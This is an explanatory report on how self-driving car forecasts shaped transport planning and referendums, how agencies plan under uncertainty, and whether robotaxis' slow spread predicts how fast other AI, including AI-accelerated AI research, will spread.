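The Bay Area staff's figure of up to 90 per cent less parking applied only if every vehicle drove itself, and researchers disagreed even about that case. Streetsblog San Francisco (2023) reported that some models predicted a 90 per cent fall, while others predicted an increase because idle cars need somewhere to wait between rides. Many researchers had assumed that a large proportion of people would use robotaxis and share them. Nico Larco, an urban design professor at the University of Oregon, and his colleagues then modelled three San Francisco neighbourhoods in detail, and the article concluded that the cars probably wouldn't revolutionise parking in dense cities.

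Nobody has measured a fall in parking caused by robotaxis, which is unsurprising given how few rides they provide. In September, Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California, or about one for every 770 residents, and only some of those rides replaced a car that would have needed parking at the destination.

Waymo's mileage allows a rough check on the 90 per cent cut in parking. Each of its cars covers about 53,000 miles a year, some 28,000 of them with passengers. The National Academies' review gives about 12,000 miles a year for an ordinary car, so a robotaxi does the work of a little over two. If parking fell in line with the number of cars, a 90 per cent cut would require each robotaxi to replace ten. This check could be off in either direction. A private car uses spaces at home, at work and at the shops, so removing it frees more than one. But a fleet has to be large enough for rush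 hour and must then park most of its cars overnight.

Planning documents tend to give separate percentages for parking and empty miles, which obscures the connection between them. A car that leaves the city centre to find a cheap space, or keeps moving until the next request, frees a space at the kerb but uses more of the road. Some of that driving replaces the circling people do now. The National Academies' review cites an estimate that the average American driver spends 17 hours a year looking for parking. A privately owned car that drove itself home after every trip would use far more road than it saved.

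### Public transport

In 2018 the Bay Area staff thought self-driving shuttles could improve buses and trains, or cheap robotaxis could take their passengers, especially in the evenings and in low-density areas where ridership was already weak. No study has yet shown robotaxis taking a measurable share of any city's public transport passengers.

The indirect evidence on whether robotaxis compete with buses is mixed. Robotaxi demand in San Francisco has been highest in dense, walkable neighbourhoods, which usually have the best bus service, so competition may start on the strong routes rather than on the weak ones where staff expected it. But demand was lower in the neighbourhoods that the state or the region classes as disadvantaged, where people are more likely to depend on buses. Nationally, 12.6 per cent of people in the highest-income households had ridden in a self-driving car, compared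 with 3.4 per cent in the lowest-income households, according to the Texas survey. That suggests few current customers were regular bus passengers.

Waymo says it wants to replace private cars. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported that a company representative made that case on a panel, and objected that Uber and Lyft had promised New Yorkers the same thing, but car ownership held up and traffic grew. In September 2026 Waymo announced a discount for Bay Area customers who also use public transport and pay for both with a linked Visa card. Advocates quoted in *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026) said it might help regional rail but was no substitute for good bus service. Data from the linked cards could eventually show how many people combine the two, if Waymo published the figures.

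Public transport could also lose funding before it loses passengers. Jarrett Walker, a consultant to transit agencies, described this risk in *The "Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete" Argument* (2026). He sees more and more open calls in the US and Canada to let public transport wither because robotaxis will replace it, and finds that the idea appeals to suburban residents who mostly see empty buses. The 2018 paper had treated lost riders as a result of competition between services. A council that cut its buses because it expected robotaxis to replace them would lose riders even if the robotaxis never came.

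## How did agencies make decisions without knowing the date?

Forecasts of self-driving cars changed what transport agencies wrote much more than what they built. It is hard to find a road or rail project that an agency cancelled, shrank or postponed because it expected self-driving cars. Campaigners used the forecasts more freely, mostly in local referendums on public transport.

### The forecasts as a campaign argument

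In November 2016 voters in Detroit, Indianapolis, Raleigh, Seattle, Los Angeles and other places decided whether to pay for more public transport. In many of these cities, according to Streetsblog's *Transit Opponents Fight Ballot Measures With the Language of Tech Futurism* (2016), opponents argued that Uber, Lyft and self-driving cars would soon make buses and trains obsolete. Seattle voters still approved a $54 billion expansion, and The Bond Buyer's *How not to do it* lists Los Angeles and Raleigh among the other places that approved new funding.

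Nashville's transit plan is the most likely case of a project that the forecasts helped to defeat. In May 2018 the city voted on the $5.4 billion plan, which included light rail and a tunnel under downtown. *Critics See Transit as Old Fashioned* (Brasuell, 2018) described opponents offering ride-hailing and self-driving cars as the alternative. They claimed that new technology would overtake the system in the 15 to 20 years it would take to build, according to Apolitical's *Why hype over driverless cars could threaten the future of public transport*. Randal O'Toole of the libertarian Cato Institute made a similar case against light rail in general. He counted nearly 6 billion Uber and Lyft rides a year, more than ten times US light-rail ridership, but his Uber figure was worldwide.

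The plan lost, with 64 per cent voting no (Human Transit, *Nashville*). Voters had many reasons to reject it besides self-driving cars. The Associated Press (2018) reported that debt and maintenance brought the total cost to about $9 billion, and that some opponents did not want the highest sales tax in the country. The mayor who had championed the plan had also resigned, according to Planetizen. No poll seems to have measured how much self-driving cars influenced the vote.

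In November 2024 Nashville voted again and approved a $3.1 billion plan with no light rail. The vote was held on the day of a presidential election, when turnout is higher. *Nashville voters return to polls to decide transportation funding* (Axios, 2024) describes both plans. The city may have left out rail because of the 2018 campaign, but the cost of rail explains the change just as well. By comparison, Phoenix voters refused to halt light-rail construction in August 2019, when Waymo was already selling rides in the city's suburbs.

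Nobody can check the Nashville campaigners' claim before 2033. Jarrett Walker's reply to such claims did not depend on when self-driving cars would arrive. In 2016, Streetsblog quoted his argument that dense cities must move large numbers of people in large vehicles whatever is invented, because "technology never changes geometry", though he allowed that low-density suburbs might be different. Waymo's cars in California average 0.73 people per mile, which does not weaken his argument.

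### Trials and rules written in advance

Agencies paid for trials, including small shuttles and pilots of connected-vehicle radios that robotaxis turned out not to need. The most useful early rule was the California Public Utilities Commission's requirement that robotaxi companies report their mileage. The commission was already collecting these reports by August 2023, ten months before Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone. The rule cost little and would have been useful even if the cars had spread slowly.

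By then self-driving cars no longer ranked high among planners' concerns. In early 2023 researchers surveyed transport agencies for the National Academies' *Developing a Guide for Incorporating Uncertainty into Long-Range Transportation Planning* (2026). Of 15 sources of uncertainty, vehicle automation came twelfth by the number of respondents who called it very important, behind funding, construction costs and working from home. The respondents were volunteers, most from state transport departments, so the ranking is only a rough guide to what planners thought.

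### Testing a project against several futures

Planners who can't predict when a technology will arrive can look for decisions that would be sound whenever it does. Ohio's transport department took this approach for its long-range plan, Access Ohio 2045, partly because staff feared that the vehicle fleet might change suddenly and nobody knew what the effects would be.

An agency can also test individual projects this way, as the Bay Area did with policies in Horizon. The agency runs its traffic model for each project in each future and favours the projects that score well in most futures.

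The regional agency for Hampton Roads, in Virginia, used four futures for its 2045 plan. One continued current trends, and the other three added growth along the water, in urban centres or in the suburbs. Staff also varied port activity, ride-hailing and the take-up of self-driving cars, which was moderate in the waterfront future and high in the suburban one. They scored every project in all four futures and ranked them by average score.

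This is the most direct link between an assumption about self-driving cars and federal funding, but the National Academies case study identifies no project that rose or fell because of the cars. The futures also differed in growth and port activity, so staff would have needed extra model runs to isolate the cars' effect.

Averaging also hides how much a project's score depends on which future occurs. A project that scores 90 in two futures and 20 in the other two has the same average as one that scores 55 in all four. Hampton Roads' staff had planned to rank projects separately for each future, but decided this would be too complicated for officials and the public.

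The Bay Area's Metropolitan Transportation Commission estimated the benefits and costs of more than 90 projects in all three of its Horizon futures and published separate results for each. One run of its travel model took about a day, so the work would have taken at least 270 days on one machine, and staff rented cloud computers instead. *Incorporating Uncertainty into Long-Range Transportation Planning* (2026), a National Academies guide for state and regional agencies, reprints some of the benefit-cost ratios. A ratio above 1 means that benefits exceed costs.

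| Project | Cost | Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes | Clean and Green | Back to the Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New commuter rail crossing under the bay | $46.1 billion | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Caltrain extension to downtown San Francisco | $4.8 billion | under 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| BART extension to Silicon Valley, second phase | $6.0 billion | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 0.6 |

The crossing does well in most futures, but the two extensions fail in all three. The scores gave the Bay Area's boards better information but did not bind them, and Plan Bay Area 2050 included the extensions anyway. Both had been in the region's plans for years, and experts consulted by the National Academies researchers said the planning process makes it difficult to reconsider such projects.

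### Expected value and largest regret

When no option is best in every future, an agency needs a rule for choosing. Suppose a region could widen a motorway for $100 million. The new lanes would be worth $220 million if few cars were self-driving by 2045, $130 million if a third were, and $20 million if nearly all were. These figures are invented, on the assumption that self-driving cars save more road space by following each other closely than they use up in extra trips.

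The region could also build in stages, spending $30 million now on land and longer bridges and deciding in 2035 whether to spend another $90 million on the lanes. Travellers would have lost ten years of benefits by then, so the lanes would be worth $180 million in the first future and $105 million in the second. In the third they would be worth less than $90 million, so the region would not build them.

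The table gives benefits minus costs in millions of dollars. The expected value assumes chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent for the three futures.

| Option | Few self-driving | A third | Nearly all | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen now | 120 | 30 | −80 | 53 | 80 |
| Build in stages | 60 | −15 | −30 | 19.5 | 60 |
| Do not widen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. If nearly all cars drive themselves, the best choice is not to widen, so widening now has a regret of 80. If few cars do, the best choice is to widen now, and building in stages has a regret of 120 − 60 = 60.

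A planner who goes by expected value widens the motorway now. A planner who wants the smallest possible regret builds in stages.

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and the record of dated predictions gives little reason to trust anyone's, but rough ones may be enough. If the other two futures keep their relative odds, staging has the higher expected value only if the chance that nearly all cars will drive themselves exceeds 52 per cent. A planner who thinks that future is less likely than not can therefore choose widening without estimating an exact probability.

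The regret rule needs no probabilities, but this means it selects staging even if the third future has only a 1 per cent chance. Its answer can also change when somebody adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the region adds the option of doubling the width of the road, with results of 200, −20 and −250. Neither rule would pick this option, but including it raises the best result in the first future to 200. The largest regret from staging then becomes 140, while the largest from widening stays at 80, so the regret rule now selects widening. An agency that uses the rule should settle its list of options before it calculates the regrets.

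### Warning signs

An agency can also wait, provided it decides in advance what would prompt it to act. The National Academies guide recommends that an agency choose the trends that matter to its plan, pick a measure for each, set a threshold for action, and make a particular office responsible for monitoring the trends.

In one of its examples, the measure is the number of crashes involving self-driving cars each year, and the suggested action is to change the policy on where they may operate. This would be a poor warning sign, because the total rises with the number of cars even if each one drives well. At the crash rates that Teoh and colleagues found, a fleet driving as much as Waymo's does now would have about 270 crashes a year, and human drivers covering the same distance would have about 860. A threshold of, say, 200 crashes would restrict the cars because there are many of them.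 Crashes per mile would be a better measure, but it needs mileage reports that most states don't require.

The threshold also has to leave time to act. Suppose the Bay Area wants a charge on empty miles in force before robotaxis do 5 per cent of the region's driving. They do about 0.13 per cent now. If that share grows by half each year and the charge takes four years to pass and set up, work has to start when the share reaches

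5 ÷ 1.5⁴ = 1 per cent,

which would be in late 2031. A rail line that takes ten years would need a threshold of 5 ÷ 1.5¹⁰ = 0.09 per cent, which robotaxis have already passed. Warning signs therefore suit charges and kerb rules much better than tunnels.

The guide found no agency that had set a threshold tied to a specific action. Kentucky comes closest. Its transport department tracks truck traffic and uses the data to rank highway priorities, updating the list every two years. Changes in truck traffic can therefore alter the ranking without anyone having to declare an emergency.

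### Building in stages

For slow projects, an agency can decide in stages. Experts in the National Academies focus groups suggested building structures that crews can extend later and leaving room for more than one technology. They also wanted each project to have set points at which managers could speed it up or pause it. Hawaii's highway department, for example, installs temporary bridges where it expects the sea to rise, which gives it time to learn which roads are worth protecting.

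In the motorway example, staging cost an extra $20 million and lost a decade of benefits. Staging is worthwhile only if the agency will learn something useful in the meantime and is willing to stop. The second condition may be harder to meet. Participants in the same focus groups said that many of the lists from which agencies fund projects rest on projections that are five to ten years old. By the time an agency has bought the land for a project, the project also has supporters.

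### Thousands of futures instead of three

Planners who consider only three or four futures may miss the combination that matters. Horizon, for example, missed a pandemic and a region where a third of cars drive themselves. Some agencies therefore use a computer to generate the futures. This approach is called decision making under deep uncertainty, where "deep" means experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works.

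The analyst first sorts the problem into the conditions outside the agency's control, the policies it could adopt, the model that links them to results, and the measures of success. A computer then draws hundreds or thousands of combinations of conditions, such as a self-driving share of 37 per cent with cheap fuel and slow growth, and runs the model for each. Finally, the analyst looks for conditions that the failures share. If a rail line loses money mainly when working from home exceeds 25 per cent, planners know to monitor that rate.

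A full travel model is too slow to run for every scenario. A thousand runs of the Bay Area's model would take nearly three years on one machine. Software from the Federal Highway Administration instead runs the model on a sample of scenarios, fits a simpler formula to the results, and uses that formula to estimate the rest.

This method uses a computer to find the conditions under which a plan fails, not to predict which future is likely. *Meeting Climate, Mobility, and Equity Goals in Transportation Planning Under Wide-Ranging Scenarios* applied it to Sacramento's 2016 regional plan. Whether the plan met its climate and mobility goals depended on population and economic growth, fuel prices and fuel efficiency. The result is limited because the study used a simple model, calibrated to a single forecast, that could only reveal weaknesses in the relationships built into it.

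A 2026 National Academies guide to uncertainty illustrates another technique with a 2018 simulation of self-driving cars in Denver. In the simulation, the number of people adopting the cars each year peaks around 2027. Readers might take that curve for a forecast, but it is almost certainly wrong, since Waymo had a few dozen cars in the city in September 2026.

Few agencies use these methods routinely. *Transportation Planning for Uncertain Times* (Lempert et al., 2022), a federal guide for regional agencies, attributes this partly to technical difficulty and partly to how agencies are organised. In *Planning in the Age of Uncertainty* (2025), the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation, lists pilots in Sacramento, Vancouver, Houston, Oregon and Boston, and asks why they have not spread. Eno also says the methods have protected agencies from overbuilding, but the report's summary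 names no project that an agency cut or enlarged as a result.

Glenn Lyons and Cody Davidson proposed in 2016 that governments decide what kind of place they want and choose investments that lead there, instead of predicting traffic and providing for it. This approach doesn't require a date for the arrival of self-driving cars, but some uncertainty remains. A region that wants less driving still has to ask whether its policies would work if robotaxis were cheap. The Bay Area did this and found that its motorway toll was less effective in the scenario with the cheapest cars.

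### Does any of this change what gets funded?

Sceptics can fairly say that scenarios let an agency look thoughtful while it puts off a decision. The National Academies guide warns against analyses that "sit on a shelf". A year after Alaska's transport department finished three scenarios for its 2050 plan, it was still working out how to connect them to its investments.

Ohio had the best approach. Its staff sorted the plan's actions into four groups (monitor, accelerate, launch and defer) and required named people to report on the first three every year. Deferring an action was therefore a recorded decision that people could question. Staff also concluded that in some cases the department should avoid committing to one technology before the market had matured. That advice could have helped agencies that bought radios for connected vehicles.

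Another complaint is that the futures can differ so much that they support any choice. The bay rail crossing either returns twice its cost or loses money, depending on the future, and a sceptic and a supporter can each quote a column. But a wide range of futures does not always produce a wide range of answers. Ohio estimated what its transport system would need through 2045 in four futures:

| Future | Total needs | The state department's part |
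|---|---|---|
| Innovation | $174.4 billion | $71.4 billion |
| Current Trends | $179.7 billion | $71.7 billion |
| Ohio Renaissance | $191.6 billion | $76.2 billion |
| Global Markets | $194.1 billion | $78.3 billion |

Across Ohio's futures, the highest total is only 11 per cent above the lowest. In the Innovation future, self-driving and connected vehicles use existing roads more efficiently, but the department's own needs are only $0.3 billion lower than under current trends. Truck traffic had a much larger effect. Staff set some of the technology adjustments by judgement, so the $0.3 billion is uncertain, but on these figures Ohio could have been wrong by decades about when self-driving cars would arrive and still asked for nearly the same money.

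The hardest objection to answer is that agencies drop the scenarios when the official forecast is due. Ohio's regional agencies must use one set of population projections for official planning, and the state's design engineers expect a single traffic figure because their standards for things like the number of lanes require one. The Bay Area also went back to one set of conditions for its formal plan. Hampton Roads avoided this by including the scenarios in its scoring, but staff underestimated the extra work and had to keep reminding people how the two were connected.

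A national government can make scenario testing harder to drop. The *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026) from Britain's Department for Transport supplies seven scenarios for testing transport schemes, so local planners do not have to invent any. But the department's *Summary of upcoming changes to uncertainty scenario guidance* reports feedback that the standard set does not work for everyone, and the department plans to help schemes develop more scenarios of their own.

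There is some evidence that planning for uncertainty affects spending, but little of it involves self-driving cars. Kentucky's truck counts affect its highway priorities, and Hawaii used its work on climate hazards to win federal funds for moving a coastal highway on Maui. Ohio's staff found that they had better discussions with decision-makers about the shrinking value of the fuel tax when they presented a range of needs instead of one number that critics could attack. They also told the National Academies researchers that a gap remained between the plan and how the department allocates its funds. In the 2023 questionnaire, 34 per cent of those who answered a question about the biggest barriers to planning for uncertainty named decision-making, including the difficulty of getting people with different views to agree, while only 15 per cent named a lack of tools.

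## Does the slow spread of self-driving cars tell us how fast other AI will spread?

It does for some uses of AI. Self-driving cars arrived years later than their makers promised and still do only a tiny share of driving, so people often cite them as a reason to expect other AI to spread slowly. The comparison is strongest where a mistake can kill someone and nobody can catch it in time. It is weak for drafting letters or writing software, where AI has already spread much faster.

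### Slow where mistakes are dangerous

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will spread slowly. They expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the economy greatly but over decades. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

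Their argument depends on distinguishing four stages that people often confuse. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use it, and diffusion is its spread through a society, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. A major advance in methods need not speed up the later stages. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line.

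Self-driving cars got stuck at the innovation stage. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, that driving produced better data, and the data improved the software. The chess program AlphaZero improved through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself, but the cars needed more than two decades because a company can't safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road to learn faster. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, draws the same contrast between Waymo's painstaking field trials and a program trained entirely on a computer.

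Narayanan and Kapoor also have evidence from other fields, including their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple statistical formulas that were decades old. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that the company Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already noticed.

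### How many nines a task needs

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that demonstrations no longer impress him. In about 2014 he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a car from the project that became Waymo, and he thought the product was nearly ready.

He described the wait that followed as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. If a system fails once in *N* attempts, then

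*work needed* = *w* × log₁₀ *N*

where *w* is the work that one nine takes.

Karpathy's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles. If trips average ten miles, that is one failure in 40,000 trips, or 4.6 nines. A demonstration that succeeds nine times out of ten has one nine, so only about 22 per cent of the work is done. For a task where one failure in 100 is acceptable, the same demonstration is half the work. (Patel also gave the human figure as seven years. At an ordinary 10,000 miles a year that is only 70,000 miles, or 3.8 nines.)

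Karpathy thought his Tesla team had gained two or three nines of reliability in five years. At that pace, going from one nine to 4.6 would take six to nine years. Waymo took about six years to go from Karpathy's ride to its public service in the Phoenix suburbs. The close match is partly luck, since Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines his team had gained and Waymo built a different system.

The formula also leaves out what happens when a system fails. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote help about 4 times per 100 rides, which would be only 1.4 nines if each stop counted as a failure. But a stopped car waiting for advice is usually harmless. Waymo could launch without solving every problem because its cars could often detect trouble and request help. Likewise, in other uses of AI, a person who checks the output and catches nine errors in ten adds one nine without any further engineering.

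Karpathy thought that failures in serious software, like failures in driving, could do great harm, because one mistake could expose the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. He also said that self-driving was not finished, because there were still few cars, they were uneconomical, and companies had not removed the human driver: "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system. Waymo's fleet has grown a good deal since then, to about 4,000 cars, but his point that the cars are uneconomical still stands.

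Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that such delays add only a little time. Ten years is longer than two to five but still soon, even with some years added for the technology to spread. That matters to anyone who plans as far ahead as transport agencies do, because both timelines fall well within a 25-year plan.

### The bets Christiano lost

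In early 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023 (Christiano 2023, *Self-driving car bets*). He made about a dozen such bets because everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60 per cent in April 2016 and had lowered it to below 50 per cent by 2018. At the deadline, he counted at most one city, Phoenix.

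In hindsight he thought he should have said 30 to 40 per cent. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he had underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". He also thought he should have given more weight to experts, who may know about obstacles that are hard to put into words. But he considered 10 per cent about as unreasonable as 60, because the technology was mature enough by 2023 that the date of the tenth city depended on many chance events, including the pandemic.

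Christiano did not conclude that AI in general would be slow, because he thought few jobs were like driving, which is mostly easy but has rare moments when a mistake is disastrous. Software engineers can write tests and review their work instead of making a long run of snap judgements. He also rejected the idea that driving was easy and that AI should have solved it long before it could do an engineer's job. People evolved to see and react quickly, so a task that feels easy to them may be harder for a computer than science is.

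He gave about a 30 per cent chance that by July 2033 AI would be as economically important as cheap simulations of human experts, which is close to his revised odds for the cars. But he stressed that insiders viewed the two forecasts differently. The people he knew in self-driving thought 30 per cent was too high for the ten cities, while the researchers he most respected in advanced AI thought it was too low for 2033.

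That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Only three of the people he consulted worked on self-driving cars, and these engineers were talking privately to a friend, with no investors to persuade. In public, executives like Elon Musk were naming very early dates. People who work on advanced AI today may also have investors to persuade when they name early dates in public, and Karpathy said that a lot of the talk about fast timelines was "honestly just fundraising".

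Christiano's second forecast was much better. In the comments under his post, he estimated that the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest cities in about two and a half years, which meant early 2026. Waymo was in six metropolitan areas that February and 14 cities by September, so he was probably off by less than a year. His first forecast had allowed about seven and a half years for something that took a little over ten. By 2023 the technology worked, and he only had to guess how fast the service would expand.

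### What software does not have to wait for

Of Patel's objections, Karpathy most readily accepted the one about cost, that running another copy of a model is far cheaper than building another car. He agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Waymo's 4,000 cars give about half a million rides a week, or roughly 18 a day each, so serving many more passengers means buying many more cars. A new chatbot user can start on the phone they already own. A chatbot company still needs more computing power as it gains users, but the same data centres can serve translators, programmers and students.

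Other AI software can spread without waiting for people to replace their cars, but that difference explains less of the slow spread of self-driving cars than some people assume. Robotaxis don't have to wait for drivers to replace their old cars either, and they still spread slowly for years because of unsolved driving problems, suspended permits and the cost of running a service at a loss.

Another objection is that most uses of AI can tolerate mistakes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* contrasts a language model, which may produce nonsense, with a car, which can kill. The contrast was clearer when language models only answered questions. Many now work as agents that change files and run programs, where nonsense can do damage. This change weakens Christiano's point about checking less, because a check works however serious the mistake would have been, as long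 as someone makes it before the damage is done.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Four Management Lessons From Self-Driving Cars* adds that driving combines sensing, quick reactions and precise physical control, each hard in itself, and that errors have severe consequences. Office work needs hardly any physical control, but the article warns managers that once AI has taken over the easier tasks, the remaining ones will be harder by definition, as happened with driving.

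Patel objected to the comparison on the grounds that self-driving engineers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, such as getting a car to respond sensibly to a person waving it down the road. He said general models now supply much of this, so putting AI to work in a new field should be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted how much of it came without extra work. Waymo's recent record partly supports him, because one of its November 2026 recalls was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which is very close to Patel's example.

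A car is a poor test of general models, however, because its software must react at once and run on a small computer. A commenter on Christiano's post worked out that Tesla's driving chip used 36 watts and that hardware drawing ten times as much would cut the car's range by about 6 per cent. A model in a data centre doesn't face that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's better reply is that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. AI may therefore have to learn each workplace separately, and firms may be reluctant to share the private data that would let it learn from all of them at once.

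### When AI speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to think the comparison could fail is that AI models now do a growing share of the work of building AI models, whereas self-driving cars never helped to design better self-driving cars.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current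 acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling overall must mean a much bigger boost for the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Her reasoning goes in steps:

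1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate and used to supply between a third and a half of the progress, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
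3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more work. She puts the boost needed today at around 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started instead from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged into the company's software, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that if the code is as good as it used to be, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He says others at METR disagree.

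Cotra thinks the acceleration could reinforce itself, and that extending the trend would lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's findings similarly and points out that its researchers saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving AI.

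In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if research on AI methods sped up without limit, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Narayanan (2026) later qualified this in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Five days after METR published its findings, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change would limit the pace of change in society more than AI's abilities would.

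The history of robotaxis partly supports each side. Faster research would probably have solved some problems sooner, such as recognising closed freeway lanes, but it would have done much less to speed up proof of safety. RAND's researchers called for 275 million miles without a death, which would take Waymo nearly 16 months to drive at its current pace, however fast its engineers work. Better simulation could replace some of those miles, but only if regulators and the public trusted it.

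AI also spread very quickly within AI research. The 2025 essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, and Anthropic's eightfold increase in code makes that look out of date. But AI companies can adopt AI more easily than almost anyone else, because their staff know the tools, don't need permission to use them and can test much of the output automatically. Their fast adoption is therefore poor evidence of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

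### Chatbots, jobs and new drugs

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. That is about a tenth of the world's people. By comparison, 5 per cent of Americans have ridden in a driverless car.

Counting users exaggerates how much of people's work involves AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Robotaxis, by contrast, account for a larger share of travel than of cars. The study is more than two years old, and the share of hours has almost certainly risen since.

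The financial evidence is also mixed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times so far in 2026. But the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026), found no financial gain for American companies outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth. Both can be true if firms buy the tools long before they reorganise around them, which would fit the history of electricity, or if many of the purchases turn out to be mistakes.

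AI has changed ordinary life less than one would expect from its number of users. Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, wrote in the newsletter article *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* that AI was "still a rounding error in everyday life". In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were adopting AI in the most normal way imaginable.

The effect on jobs was also uneven when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay. They reported substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, whose work people can check before relying on it. In most occupations researchers had studied, AI helped professionals more than it replaced them, and their gains were modest.

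Customer service is harder to hand over to AI because callers hear its mistakes immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these mistakes much less serious than driving errors, but still serious enough to make it difficult for AI to learn from real customers.

Medicine is much closer to driving. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but like any other drug, it needs trials on people before regulators will approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experiments on people burden society, and that this sets a hard limit on how fast such knowledge can grow. AI may shorten the search for a drug, but trials still have to follow patients long enough to see what happens to them.

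### Which uses resemble driving?

These cases differ in how serious a mistake would be, how easily someone can check the output before it does harm, whether each new customer needs new equipment, and whether an outside body must approve the use. The table sorts some uses by these features. The ratings are rough judgements, and a single use can vary a lot.

| Use | Cost of a mistake | Check before harm? | New equipment | Outside permit | Like driving? |
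|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Deaths | No, the car must act at once | A car for every 18 or so rides a day | Yes | – |
| New drugs | Deaths | Yes, but trials take years | Little | Yes | Mostly |
| Hospital warning systems | Deaths | Partly, if staff aren't swamped by false alarms | Little | Often | Mostly |
| Court filings | Can be high for the client | Yes, by a lawyer, but there may be no single right answer | None | Rarely | Partly |
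| Live customer calls | Usually money | Hardly, during the call | None | Rarely | A little |
| Business software | From trivial to very high | Yes, by tests and review | None | Rarely | A little |
| Drafting and searching | Usually small | Yes, by the reader | None | No | No |

Software is the hardest row to judge because Karpathy and Christiano disagree about it. Karpathy is right that the worst software failures are enormous, but teams can run new code on a copy of their system, release it to a few users first and withdraw it if it fails. Developers can't do the same with a car on a public road. The amount of code that Anthropic now merges fits Christiano's view better, though outsiders can't tell how many serious mistakes came with it.

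How much harm a mistake does and whether people can check for it seem to matter most, partly because they influence the other features. Governments require permits mainly where errors are dangerous and customers can't judge the risk for themselves. Still, a product whose mistakes do little harm won't necessarily spread fast. Starship's small robots, which deliver groceries along pavements at low speed, had already reached Level 4, and a collision with one is unlikely to kill anybody. According to figures collected by a commenter on Christiano's post, Starship's total deliveries rose from 2 million in October 2021 to 4 million in April 2023, or about 110,000 a month, while Waymo now gives half a million rides a week. Starship needs a robot for each delivery under way, and perhaps not many people want groceries brought by one.

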